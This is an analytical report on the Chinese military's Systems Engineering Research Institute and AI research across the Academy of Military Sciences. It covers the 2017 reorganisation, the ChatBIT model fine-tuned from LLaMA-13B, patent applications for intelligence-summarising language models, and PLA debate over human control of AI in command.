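# The PLA's Systems Engineering Research Institute and AI research at the Academy of Military Sciences

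## What is the Systems Engineering Research Institute, and how did it join the Academy of Military Sciences?

The Systems Engineering Research Institute (系统工程研究院) is a technical research body of the Chinese military in Beijing. It belongs to the Academy of Military Sciences, the military's highest research organisation, which it joined in 2017 with five other institutes. Its best-documented work is on information system security and weapons simulation, and a well-known AI scientist publishes under its name. Little else about it is publicly documented. Much of the best analysis of the academy dates from 2018 to 2021, so some organisational details may have changed.

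The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's military and answers to the Chinese Communist Party. The Central Military Commission (CMC), chaired by Xi Jinping, commands it. The Academy of Military Sciences, founded in 1958, reports directly to the CMC. Its scholars first worked on Marxist military theory and later studied foreign militaries for lessons. Their central task is doctrine, the official guidance on how to use forces in war, according to Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University in *China's "New" Academy of Military Science* (China Brief, 2019). By 2021 the academy's research had broadened to more than 60 major disciplines, including information systems, engineering, military medicine and chemical defence, according to *军事科学院简介* (2021), Peking University's Chinese-language profile of the academy.

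Systems engineering means designing many parts to work as one. The term goes back to Bell Telephone Laboratories in the early 1940s. Makers of communications equipment and aircraft had found that good components do not necessarily make a good system, according to *An integration engineering framework for machine learning in healthcare*.

A systems engineer looks at how all the parts of a system work together. For example, a coastal battery may have to hit a warship far out at sea. A satellite finds the ship, a headquarters on shore picks the target, and the battery fires a missile that switches on its own radar near the end of its flight. If the satellite picture takes twenty minutes to reach the battery, a ship at 30 knots will have moved about 18 kilometres. If the missile's radar searches a strip only ten kilometres wide, the missile can miss even though the satellite, headquarters and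 missile all work as designed. The systems engineer decides whether to spend money on a faster link or a wider search. When the parts have their own managers and can operate alone, as a satellite network and a missile brigade can, engineers call the whole a "system of systems" (体系 in Chinese military writing).

### The 2017 reform

Xi reorganised the PLA in two rounds. The first, in late 2015 and 2016, created a new joint command structure and abolished the four general departments, the large headquarters for staff work, political work, logistics and armaments through which the CMC had run the forces. The second, in 2017, changed military education and the structure of units at lower levels, and also reorganised the academy.

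Sometime that year a high-level CMC commission began to set principles for reforming military research. In July Xi presented new flags to the leaders of the academy, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the PLA's technical university. He told the academy to build itself into a "world-class" research institution. The academy then changed its internal structure quickly. Six institutes that had belonged to the general departments moved into it. The academy kept its own theory departments but consolidated them in two new institutes, one for the study of war and one for political work. That made eight:

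| Institute | Chinese name | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| War Institute | 战争研究院 | The academy's theory departments |
| Military Political Work Institute | 军队政治工作研究院 | The academy's theory departments |
| Systems Engineering Research Institute | 系统工程研究院 | Former general departments |
| National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology (NIIDT) | 国防科技创新研究院 | Former general departments |
| Military Medicine Institute | 军事医学研究院 | Former general departments |
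| Chemical Defense Institute | 防化研究院 | Former general departments |
| National Defense Engineering Institute | 国防工程研究院 | Former general departments |
| Military Legal Systems Institute | 军事法制研究院 | Former general departments |

The new structure also had a graduate department and two research centres, the Evaluation and Demonstration Center (评估论证中心) and the Military Science Information Center (军事科学信息中心). NIIDT is the member with a dedicated AI centre.

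This list is Wuthnow's, and others differ slightly. The *China Defence Universities Tracker*, a database from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), omits the legal institute and adds the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI) also records an academy name for that centre, but ties it to the Strategic Support Force, a branch that the PLA created in the first round of reform and dissolved in 2024. All three sources, however, place the Systems Engineering Research Institute in the academy.

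The CMC gave the presidency of the enlarged academy to Lieutenant General Yang Xuejun, who has a doctorate in engineering and had been president of NUDT. Wuthnow treats the choice as a symbol of the academy's turn towards technology. That reading is fair, since five of the six incoming institutes have technical or scientific names.

The PLA grades its organisations as well as its officers, and at the same time the academy's grade fell one step, from theatre command leader to theatre command deputy leader. The National Defense University's grade fell too, so the change does not seem to be a judgement on the academy in particular. The academy still takes tasks directly from the CMC and submits its reports directly to it.

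The merger may not have changed much for the engineers at first. Wuthnow argues that innovative projects were already under way in the predecessor organisations and would have continued without it. The leadership wanted the merger to bring technical researchers closer to the people who write doctrine, who had previously had little if any contact with the PLA's scientists. In early 2019, Academy staff suggested to outsiders that scholars still kept largely to their own communities, at scattered sites in and outside Beijing, and there were few examples of cooperation between institutes. This evidence is informal and dates from less than two years after the Academy was reorganised. Wuthnow suggested watching for papers with authors from several institutes, and for institutes moving to shared sites, as signs that the merger was taking effect.

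The academy also hired 120 new researchers in 2017 under a programme for young civilian specialists and began a second phase in mid-2018. It is unknown how many of the recruits went to the Systems Engineering Research Institute.

### Origins, laboratories and people

Wuthnow does not record which general department had owned the institute. The armaments department is the most likely, because CASI places the Defense Science and Technology Key Laboratory of Weapons and Equipment Systems Research inside the institute. The army's counterpart to this laboratory sits under the CMC Equipment Development Department, which took over from the armaments department. This inference rests on a single comparison, and a founding document would be stronger evidence. CASI also gives the institute an alias, the Beijing Institute of Systems Engineering (北京系统工程研究所). This may be a predecessor's name or one that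 staff still use, but the database does not specify which.

The laboratory has a second, official English name, the National Key Laboratory for Complex Systems Simulation. The "systems" in its Chinese title are 体系, or systems of systems. The two names together suggest that its staff model how multiple weapons perform together, which would let planners compare mixes of equipment before buying any. CASI lists several similar laboratories. The navy and the air force each have one in their own research academies, the army has the one already mentioned, and the Space Engineering University has one for electronic equipment. The institute's laboratory is the only one whose title includes neither a service nor a type of equipment, and one of its Chinese aliases includes the word for "overall" (总体), so it probably deals with the equipment of the PLA as a whole.

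The institute's other laboratory in the CASI database works on information system security. Its director in 2022 was Yu Quan, a researcher at the institute, according to China Daily's biography *Yu Quan* (2022). Yu also held senior posts in civilian science. He was honorary dean of the cyberspace security school at Southeast University and of a communications school in Xi'an, and a professor at five more universities, including Zhejiang, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. He also led the expert steering group of a major programme on space-based information networks at the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which funds much of the country's civilian basic research. The biography does not name the head of the institute.

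The institute probably has more than these two laboratories. According to Peking University, the academy had six national key laboratories in 2021 and more than 200 at the military, provincial or ministerial level. Neither the ASPI nor the CASI database lists the institute's departments, so they don't show how far its work extends to logistics or energy. The academy does conduct energy research. Wuthnow cites a June 2018 Chinese newspaper report that praised academy researchers for a coal-based diesel fuel for ground equipment, but does not say which institute did the work.

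By April 2018 the institute itself had set up a joint research centre with the China Aerospace Academy of Systems Science and Engineering, a research body in China's space industry. China Brief groups the centre with other ties between the Academy of Military Sciences and civilian organisations, such as a collaboration with Guangzhou University on robotics and "intelligent manufacturing". All of them serve military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of sharing technology, people and money between civilian and military research. A shared centre for systems engineering makes sense for both partners, since large space projects also involve fitting many parts together. The 2018 announcement does not show what the centre has produced.

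### Bodies with similar names

That partner is also the easiest body to mistake for the institute. Both do systems engineering in Beijing, and they have shared a centre since 2018. Their papers differ in the affiliation line. For example, Yu, Li and Yu (2018), in *Development and Application of Systems Science and Systems Engineering*, list the aerospace academy with the postcode 100048 and do not mention the Academy of Military Sciences there, so a paper like theirs is not evidence of what the military institute does.

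English translations add to the confusion because the Chinese word 院 is translated as both "institute" and "academy". The military institute appears as the "System Engineering Research Institute" in China Daily, the "System Engineering Institute" in China Brief and the "Institute of Systems Engineering" in the databases of ASPI and CASI. The air force's research academy also has an Institute of Systems Engineering (空军研究院系统工程所), which runs the air force laboratory for simulating complex aviation systems. Readers of an English paper cannot tell the two institutes apart unless it names the parent organisation.

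The Key Laboratory of Information Systems Engineering is also easy to confuse with the institute's own laboratory for information system security. CASI assigns it to NUDT and two defence industry institutes, one of which is the 28th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned electronics company, in Nanjing. Laboratories of this class often omit the word "defence" from their names on publications, and China Daily omits it from the name of Yu's laboratory. The safest identifier for the institute is its full Chinese name, 军事科学院系统工程研究院, which begins with the academy's name.

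### AI work under the institute's name

Li Deyi's essay on AI, *Intelligence creates the future, and the future is here* (2026), in the Chinese journal *Science & Technology Review*, lists that string as his affiliation. The English version is "Academy of Systems Engineering, Academy of Military Sciences", another variant of the name.

Li is a senior figure in Chinese AI. *李德毅* (2019), a biography from Hangzhou Dianzi University, where he is an honorary professor, lists a doctorate from Edinburgh, the rank of major general, membership of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the presidency of China's national AI society. Like Yu, he has held a post at the National Natural Science Foundation, where he directed the information science department. The biography does not mention the institute, so the link comes from the affiliation in the essay, which Li submitted in December 2025. That is good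 evidence that he belonged to the institute then, but it does not show when he joined, or whether he runs any research there or holds a largely honorary position.

The essay is a commentary on history and philosophy. Li describes three cognitive revolutions. In the first, writing and education let people pass knowledge from one generation to the next. In the second, the science of the past 500 years led to industrial civilisation. In the third, which AI is now bringing about, human and machine intelligence complement each other and create things together. He distinguishes "thinking soft constructs" from "material hard constructs", and proposes matter, energy, structure and time as a common basis for human and machine cognition. He does not mention weapons, command systems or other military uses in the abstract.

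The essay draws on a much older research programme. Seven of its 27 references are to Li's own publications, the earliest from 2000, and four of those deal with uncertainty. His best-known method for handling uncertainty is the cloud model, which represents vague concepts such as "young" in a computer. It describes a concept with three numbers: a typical value, say 25 years, how widely the concept spreads around that value, and how uncertain the spread itself is. To produce one example, a program uses the second and third numbers to draw a spread at random. It then draws an age with that spread and assigns it a degree of membership in "young", which falls as the age moves away from 25. Thousands of repetitions give a cloud of points instead of a single curve, so the same age can count as more or less "young", much as different people would judge it differently.

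This is real technical work in AI, but Li and two co-authors published their main English paper on the model in 2009, eight years before the institute joined the academy. The work shows the expertise Li brought with him, but does not show that the institute has a current AI programme.

Searches for other papers have so far been limited to one of arXiv, where AI researchers post preprints, and one of PubMed, the index of biomedical papers. Neither found AI research under the institute's name. A search can easily miss a paper because the name has at least five English versions. Neither search covered patents or procurement tenders, where a military engineering body's applied work is more likely to appear. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much AI research the institute does, and even weaker evidence about classified projects.

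ASPI's database supports the same conclusion and has a similar weakness. It places the academy's AI research in NIIDT and names no laboratory at the Systems Engineering Research Institute, although CASI lists two. Both laboratories work in fields where machine learning has obvious uses, such as detecting intruders on a network or playing the enemy in a simulated battle. It would be surprising if engineers there had ignored it, but the laboratories' names alone do not show that they use it.

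## Which other institutes of the academy work on AI, and how do they relate to it?

At least four other bodies in the academy work on AI or related fields: NIIDT, the War Institute, the Military Science Information Center and the medical institute. NIIDT has the centres dedicated to AI and unmanned systems, while the others mostly apply AI to their own subjects. In 2024 the War Institute, the information centre and the Systems Engineering Research Institute each tried to patent a language-model tool for much the same intelligence work. There is little public evidence that the academy's institutes work together on AI.

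### NIIDT and its centres

In early 2018 NIIDT founded an Artificial Intelligence Research Center under Dai Huadong and an Unmanned Systems Research Center under Yan Ye. A year later each had more than 100 research staff, according to *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report draws on meetings in 2018 with Chinese officials, including leaders of military AI research, so the staff figures may come from the centres themselves.

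CNAS ranked NIIDT's two centres among the largest and fastest-growing government AI research organisations in the world, but they were much smaller than the leading companies. SenseTime, a Chinese computer vision company, had about 600 full-time researchers at the time, and Google's DeepMind had around 700 staff of all kinds. The figures and the directors' names date from February 2019 and are too old to describe the centres today.

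The AI centre's staff did basic research with both civilian and military uses. They applied machine learning to robotics, wireless communications, cybersecurity and swarm networking (keeping many drones in contact as they move and an enemy jams some of them). CNAS thought the centre probably also did classified work.

NIIDT has a third line of research, on "frontier interdisciplinary" (前沿交叉) technologies such as biotechnology and quantum technology, according to Kania's *Minds at War*, an article in the US defence journal PRISM from around the start of 2020. CNAS's total of just over 200 researchers covers only AI and unmanned systems, so the whole institute was larger.

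NIIDT is almost certainly part of the academy, although CNAS places it under NUDT. Kania, Wuthnow and ASPI all place it in the academy, and a NIIDT researcher who published in 2024 gave an affiliation that begins with the academy's name (军事科学院国防科技创新研究院). Sources also differ on its origin. Wuthnow lists it among the six institutes that moved into the academy in 2017, while Kania writes that the academy launched it. Both could be right if the academy took over an existing institute and then added new centres.

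NIIDT also has several English names. Wuthnow calls it the "National Defense S&T Innovation Institute", and "Defense Innovation Institute" may be a newer version. The Beijing postcode on the 2024 paper, 100071, can help identify the institute's work.

The academy also has a joint laboratory or partnership with Tianjin University on "human-machine hybrid intelligence", which combines human and machine judgement. Kania does not say which institute runs it, but NIIDT and the medical institute are both candidates. Kania calls the medical institute by its older name, the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, and describes its research on brain-machine interfaces. Wang Changyong's group there has recorded brain signals through the scalp and from implants in macaques. The institute's former president, the genomics researcher He Fuchu, became a vice-president of the enlarged academy. The academy's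 president, Yang Xuejun, had done research in supercomputing and AI.

### The War Institute and the information centre

The War Institute contains most of the academy's theorists of war, but it also has a laboratory, the Joint Operations Lab Center (联合作战实验中心). Wuthnow noted in China Brief that in January 2018 the official newspaper People's Daily praised the laboratory for developing, within a few months, new ways to simulate joint campaigns in computer-assisted wargames. Such a simulation gives each side forces and a plan, applies rules for who detects and hits whom, and runs the campaign many times to estimate how often the plan works. Staff can then change the plan and run it again. The laboratory's speed suggests that it adapted older models. A machine-learning system could play the opposing side in such a game, but Wuthnow does not report that the newspaper praised any work on AI.

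There is better evidence of AI work elsewhere in the War Institute. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver 2025), a report for the security company Recorded Future on the Chinese military's use of generative AI in intelligence, describes a patent application the institute filed in June 2024. The application covers a method that uses a large language model to turn online reports of political, economic and other events into structured datasets for strategic analysis. For example, a news story about a naval exercise might become a row with a date, a place and the countries involved. The inventors discussed fine-tuning a model through OpenAI's interface for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

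The Military Science Information Center, now usually called the Military Science Information Research Center (军事科学信息研究中心), has published more on generative AI than the War Institute, judging by Haver's survey. In November 2023 its researchers examined how the technology could support intelligence on foreign defence science. They wanted it to help analysts learn unfamiliar fields, find links in large amounts of data and check their own conclusions for bias. They noted that no language model existed for this specialised work, that there was too little text to train one, and that state secrets were hard to use as training data. They also warned that foreign competitors could plant fake technical documents. They recommended introducing the technology gradually and having people and models take turns working on a product.

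In a paper from the centre in early 2024, *Intelligence Enhancement and Intelligence Limitations for Class ChatGPT-Like Empowered Command and Control*, Sun and colleagues traced how information flows through a commander's decision cycle. They concluded that tools like ChatGPT could greatly improve a commander's understanding of the situation, but that their limitations could have catastrophic consequences.

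### ChatBIT

ChatBIT is the best-documented AI project with authors from the academy. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presented it that June in a defence technology journal from NUDT. Three of the six authors, including the first, were at the Beijing Institute of Technology, whose initials probably gave the model its name. One was at Minzu University of China. The other two, Geng Guotong of the information centre and Li Weiwei of NIIDT, came from the academy. Beijing's natural science foundation, a civilian funder, gave the project a grant.

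The team wanted a model for open-source intelligence, which analysts draw from public material such as news sites, but existing language models invented too many facts for this work. They therefore took LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta released in February 2023, and trained it further on about 100,000 military dialogue records collected online. In the Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) call the base model Llama 2. However, the paper's abstract names LLaMA-13B, and the release date in the Reuters report fits the first generation of Llama models.

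This further training, called fine-tuning, adjusts a finished model using far fewer examples than the original training. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) cites the ChatBIT paper when explaining low-rank adaptation, so the team probably used this method, which takes less computing power than full fine-tuning. It leaves each large table of weights, W, unchanged and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to W. In LLaMA-13B, a typical W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold only about 82,000 numbers, few enough for a university laboratory to train.

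To test ChatBIT, the team compared it with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot also built on LLaMA-13B. They scored both models' answers to military questions by how closely the wording matched reference answers:

| Measure | What it counts | ChatBIT's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Word sequences in the model's answer that also occur in the reference | 2.39 |
| ROUGE-1 | Single words in common | 3.21 |
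| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of neighbouring words in common | 2.26 |
| ROUGE-L | The longest series of words in the same order, allowing gaps | 1.59 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information. The scores only weakly support this because they measure wording, not truth. If a reference answer gives a missile's range as 1,500 kilometres and the model writes 500, nearly every word still matches. Training on military dialogues would also bring a model's phrasing closer to the reference answers, even if it learned few new facts. The test is therefore a poor measure of invented facts, the problem the project was meant to solve.

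In the paper's examples, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, while Vicuna got it wrong. ChatBIT also explained more fully how Chinese analysts measure a weapon's contribution to combat power. These examples are more direct evidence of accuracy than the scores, but the authors chose them.

The Reuters report made ChatBIT widely known in November 2024. Reuters wrote that ChatBIT had outperformed models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's best. That figure is for Vicuna and comes from its own developers. Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any PLA use of Meta's models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta's terms ban military uses, but the company has few ways to enforce them once anyone can download a model. China's defence ministry and the researchers did not reply to Reuters.

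Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or word fragments, used to train most language models. The comparison is a little unfair, because the team was fine-tuning LLaMA-13B, which had already been trained on about a trillion tokens, and fine-tuning needs far less data. But her doubt that the records added new capabilities is reasonable, because a small dataset can teach a model a field's vocabulary and style more easily than broad knowledge.

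ChatBIT's developers hoped to extend it from intelligence analysis to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. They did not say whether anyone had put it into service. Cheung credits the model to academy researchers and concludes that China's adaptations of Llama are improving the country's defence capabilities. The ChatBIT paper does not support such a strong claim. It shows that two academy researchers helped four university colleagues apply a common, inexpensive technique to a model that was already more than a year old.

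### Work after ChatBIT

Geng continued this line of research. In December 2024, a team from the information centre, with Geng as first inventor, applied for a patent on a fine-tuned model that reads English-language websites and writes news briefs in Chinese. The application refers to Llama and to several Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen and ChatGLM, from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI.

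The Systems Engineering Research Institute had entered the same field three months earlier, in September 2024, when it applied for a patent on a system that summarises open-source intelligence with a large language model and smaller, cheaper ones. The title refers to "distillation", in which a small model learns to imitate a large model's output. The application is direct evidence of applied AI work at the institute, which the searches for its papers had missed. The inventors' long list of language models is less informative, because they cannot have used all of them. It includes Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, which DeepMind never released to the public.

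Haver warns that developers have reason to exaggerate what such tools can do. These patent applications describe designs and don't prove that analysts use the tools.

The survey ended in May 2025, and its latest academy document is Geng's application from December 2024, so it cannot show what the academy's researchers have done with newer models since then. They have probably adopted some, because the PLA as a whole very likely took up the Chinese company DeepSeek's models quickly in early 2025, but the procurement records behind that judgement do not single out the academy. Patents will also show any such work late, since an application in China can take 18 months to become public.

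Newer work can be hard to attribute to a particular institute. In July 2026, PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, interviewed Zhang Shuangxi about AI and identified him only as a researcher at "a certain institute" (某院) of the academy. Chinese military media often hide a unit's name this way. The word 院 suggests one of the institutes rather than the information centre, whose name ends in 中心, but it doesn't indicate which institute.

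Zhang's answers do not identify his institute either, as he mentioned no project at the academy. He described AI's move from transmitting information to "autonomous cognition", and its uses in medicine, factories and weather forecasting. He rated China as level with the world's leaders overall and ahead in some fields, but weak in basic theory, advanced chips and sensors, and slow to move research from the laboratory to industry. His general interest in AI does not establish that he works at NIIDT, because Li Deyi writes on similarly broad themes under the name of the Systems Engineering Research Institute.

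### Who does what

The academy's bodies can be compared by their main task, but the evidence for each is uneven:

| Body | Main task | Documented | Inferred from names and publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIIDT | Algorithms and autonomy | AI and unmanned systems centres with over 100 researchers each (2019); one ChatBIT author (2024) | It is still the academy's main centre for AI |
| Systems Engineering Research Institute | Integration of systems | Laboratories for simulation and information security; patent application on summarising intelligence (2024) | Its engineers use AI in simulation and network defence |
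| Military Science Information Center | Analysis of information | Papers on generative AI (2023–24); one ChatBIT author and a patent application (2024) | Its own analysts are the intended users of its tools |
| War Institute | Theory of war | Computer models of joint campaigns (2018); patent application on event data (2024) | Its campaign models now include AI |

The division is clearest for NIIDT, because it had whole centres devoted to AI. The line between the Systems Engineering Research Institute and the information centre is less clear. Summarising public reports is ordinary work for an information centre but unexpected for systems engineers. The engineers may have wanted the invention as part of a larger command system, or they may have needed it to keep up with foreign technology in their own field. Its description fits either explanation.

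### Do the institutes work together?

Wuthnow found few examples of cooperation in early 2019. He proposed papers with authors from several institutes as one sign of progress. ChatBIT partly meets this test, with one author each from NIIDT and the information centre, but the university that led the project may have connected them. The merger was also meant to bring engineers closer to the people who write doctrine, and neither NIIDT nor the information centre writes it. A joint paper from NIIDT and the War Institute would be better evidence of progress.

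Wuthnow also suggested watching for institutes that move to shared sites. The ChatBIT paper gives the postcode 100011 for the information centre and 100071 for NIIDT, so the two were probably still on separate sites in 2024.

The three patent applications from 2024 also suggest separate work, since Haver attributes each to a single body. The three tools produce different things (datasets, summaries and news briefs) but share many technical problems, which a closely integrated academy might have tackled together.

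The projects may be separate simply because language models have made this kind of tool much easier to build. In 2017 a group of war theorists who wanted software to read and classify thousands of news reports would probably have needed help from AI specialists. By 2024 they could adapt a commercial model through an online interface, as the War Institute's inventors proposed. A lack of joint papers on such tools is therefore weaker evidence of a failed merger than it would have been in 2019.

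## How does the academy advise the Central Military Commission, and what has it said about AI?

The academy advises the CMC mainly by carrying out research tasks, reporting the results and drafting doctrine. It also drafts China's defence white papers. Most of the advice is secret. In public, academy researchers have written that AI could help commanders but could also mislead them disastrously, and a former vice-president has called for UN limits on military AI. No public evidence shows that the academy's advice led to any particular Chinese decision on AI. By August 2026 purges had left the CMC with only two active members, which makes it even harder to tell who acts on the academy's reports.

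### The channels

The academy advises the CMC most directly through research tasks. The CMC sets a question and the academy reports back, with no other headquarters in between, according to Wuthnow's 2019 article in China Brief. For example, the commission might ask how cheap drones would change a landing on a defended coast. Outsiders would not normally see the question or the answer.

The academy also advises the Party's central leadership. Peking University's profile describes it as a "brain trust" for both that leadership and the CMC, and it was in the first group of institutions to join a national think-tank programme. Menegazzi wrote in *Chinese Military Think Tanks* (2015) that military think tanks usually reach top leaders through closed meetings and internal reports. Informal conversations with Party officials are also common, and these may leave no written record.

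The academy probably has more influence through the doctrine it writes than through its reports. A leader can ignore a report, but commanders have to plan and train according to doctrine once the CMC issues it. The academy writes doctrine for every level of war, from small units to national strategy. Most of it is classified, so it is hard to tell which ideas came from the academy and which the CMC added or removed.

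Defence white papers explain Chinese policy to the public and to foreign governments. Drafting them gives the academy some control over their wording, but leaders may already have decided the policy.

Western analysts have long said that academy researchers also write speeches for military leaders and sit on groups that draft important documents. There is less evidence for these two roles, and neither Wuthnow nor Menegazzi mentions them. It is plausible that researchers sit on drafting groups, since a white paper needs input from many departments. No academy researcher is publicly known to have written a Chinese leader's speech on AI.

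The only figures for this work come from PLA Daily, which reported in May 2018 that the academy had more than 3,300 research tasks under way and had sent over 100 high-level reports to higher authorities. The newspaper published the figures a few days before news of an inspection visit by Xi, when the academy had good reason to look productive. The tasks may include laboratory work in fields such as medicine and fuel, and the newspaper did not say how many came from the CMC. The number of reports doesn't show who read them, whether anyone acted on them, or whether any were about AI.

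### Why Xi wanted theory and technology together

Chinese military analysts have long argued that new technology makes an army stronger only if its doctrine changes too. In December 2014 the academy scholar Zhao Xiaozhuo cited the example of Carl von Clausewitz, the 19th-century Prussian theorist whose idea of a "centre of gravity" applied Newton's physics to war. Zhao also praised the US military for building technology into doctrine that then guided its campaigns.

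For example, suppose a commander receives 200 cheap drones and a manual written for crewed aircraft. If he follows it, he will send the drones out in small groups and try to bring them all home, although their main advantage may be that they are expendable. To write a better manual, a theorist has to learn from engineers how many drones can stay in contact under jamming, and the engineers have to learn which missions matter most to commanders.

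In July 2017 Xi told the academy to integrate military theory closely with science and technology. He repeated this in May 2018 and asked for research results to reach the forces. Two months later an academy scholar wrote in Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal, that theorists should make better use of quantitative analysis. In November 2026, PLA Daily's *智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用* (2026) discussed how AI could help put military theory into practice.

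### AI in the strategy textbooks

Two institutions have published books called *The Science of Military Strategy* (战略学), and readers often confuse them:

| Publisher | Editions up to 2020 | AI content |
|---|---|---|
| Academy of Military Sciences | 1987, 2001, 2013 | Almost none in 2013 |
| National Defense University | 1999, 2015, with revisions in 2017 and 2020 | Some references to intelligentization in 2017, more in 2020 |

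The academy's book carries unusual weight. Dozens of senior PLA authors work on an edition for years and produce a heavily vetted consensus, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* (2015). The 2013 edition acknowledged that China had forces for attacking computer networks, after official publications had repeatedly denied offensive activity of this kind. The book could therefore discuss sensitive technology when the PLA was ready.

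They still wrote almost nothing about AI, robotics or big data. Wuthnow says this was partly because the technologies were new and partly because the authors lacked contact with scientists. Newness alone may explain how little they wrote about AI, because the modern deep learning boom had begun only about a year before the book came out.

Wuthnow compared the 2017 and 2020 revisions of the university's book in *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook*, published by the Jamestown Foundation. The 2020 postscript gives the shift towards intelligentization as one reason for the revision. A new section on the character of war describes the "rapid development of military intelligentization", and most of the chapters on the services now treat intelligentization as a requirement for building forces. The navy chapter, for example, calls for research on "intelligentized equipment", whereas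 the 2017 text dealt with mechanised and information systems.

These passages are fairly general, and PLA writers use "intelligentization" for much more than AI, including hypersonic weapons and biotechnology. A deputy commandant of the university led the team that drafted the 2020 book, and the other three leaders Wuthnow names also worked there. The book is therefore good evidence of what the PLA was teaching its senior officers, but it does not show what the academy thought about AI by then.

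In 2021 it was unclear whether the academy would publish another edition. PLA contacts had suggested to Wuthnow that the university might now handle strategy while the academy dealt with lower levels of war. This split would make the academy less visible to outsiders. It could also bring the academy closer to the practical use of AI, because guidance at those levels covers matters such as how a unit uses its drones.

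### AI and the human commander

The academy's researchers have been fairly cautious about AI in command. Early in 2024, Sun and colleagues warned about tools like ChatGPT in a paper on whether commanders can rely on them. The same year He Lei, a former vice-president of the academy, called for the United Nations to limit military AI through rules between states. Because he no longer held his post, his call is weak evidence of the academy's position and even weaker evidence of what it tells the CMC in private.

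The CMC's own public position is easier to establish, because PLA Daily is its official newspaper. For *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number of articles that gave human commanders the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. According to these articles, AI can process information and suggest plans, but only a human can bear responsibility for war.

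Over the same years, the newspaper's coverage of AI grew from 967 articles to 2,513. If the share of articles defending the commander's authority had stayed the same, there would have been about 117 of them in 2025. Most of the increase in such articles therefore comes from greater coverage of AI, though their share also rose somewhat. Lim counted keywords and nearby phrases, so the figures measure how often the newspaper used this language, not what officers believe. They also do not separate the academy's writers from others.

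PLA Daily discusses three degrees of human control. With a human "in the loop", a person approves the machine's action before it happens. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", it acts without approval or supervision. Under the newspaper's line, a commander may delegate some decisions within limits, as long as he can still intervene.

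An August 2026 article in the academy's journal China Military Science seems to go further. Its author, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, heads the PLA's Army Engineering University. The Ukrainian news site Internetua (2026) reported that he wanted the PLA to gather huge amounts of combat data, use algorithms to produce the best plans and use AI to automate decisions in real time. Internetua's report appears to be a translation from Bloomberg, and after so much translation it is hard to tell whether Zhu wanted AI to make the decisions or only prepare them faster.

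A second article in the journal was closer to PLA Daily's line. Its authors, from the Army Engineering University and NUDT, wanted people and machines to make decisions together, with algorithms helping commanders to process information and draw up plans. Neither article had a reported author who worked at the academy. The arguments aren't necessarily the academy's policy, though the journal's editors evidently thought them worth publishing.

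Xi had called in July for wider military use of AI and unmanned systems, and he also raised AI when discussing military modernisation at a Politburo study session. The articles fit his call, but they came out so soon afterwards that they were probably written before it.

In principle, wider use of AI is compatible with human command. A commander can use thousands of drones and still approve each attack, but this becomes harder as the fighting gets faster. An officer with ten seconds to check a machine's plan formally has final authority but has little chance of finding its mistakes.

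### How much influence does the academy have?

The main evidence for the academy's influence is its direct link to the CMC and its role in writing doctrine. According to the Jamestown Foundation's 2015 article, the academy is far more central to China's strategic thought than comparable American institutions are to that of the United States. If the PLA adopts detailed rules for AI in command, academy staff will very likely help write them.

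The academy's influence on particular decisions is much harder to show, because the reports are secret and officers who publish often speak only for themselves. Menegazzi adds that many of the uniformed experts at international conferences are academics who have never served on active duty, and that Western analysts disagree about how far they speak for the PLA.

The academy also has competitors, including a think tank at the National Defense University, which Menegazzi listed among the leading military think tanks in 2015, and the CMC's own Science and Technology Commission. When Xi supports an idea that academy researchers share, it may have come from the academy, one of these competitors, or Xi himself. Menegazzi expected Xi's emphasis on loyalty to make military think tanks follow the Party's line. If she was right, the academy may agree with Xi simply because it is following him.

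The 2017 merger is the most suggestive example of influence, but it is inconclusive. Zhao had argued for combining technology and doctrine less than three years before Xi ordered the academy to do it, but the idea was already common among Chinese analysts, and Zhao's essay was about doctrine in general. There is no similar sequence for AI, and Xi's call in July 2026 cannot be traced to a report, a draft or an adviser from the academy.

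### The academy's leaders and the purges

The latest public listings still name Yang Xuejun as president and Ling Huanxin, since June 2023, as political commissar, the officer responsible for Party control. It is uncertain whether either man still holds his post. Both are full generals, and by February 2026 Xi had purged, or possibly purged, 41 of 47 officers who held that rank in 2022 or reached it later, according to *The Purges Within China’s Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026).

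Lin and colleagues include military academies among the affected bodies but do not say which ones. They name three full generals outside the CMC whom Xi could promote to it immediately, and neither Yang nor Ling is among them. Their absence from the list could be a sign of trouble, but both men are in their sixties and may be too old for promotion.

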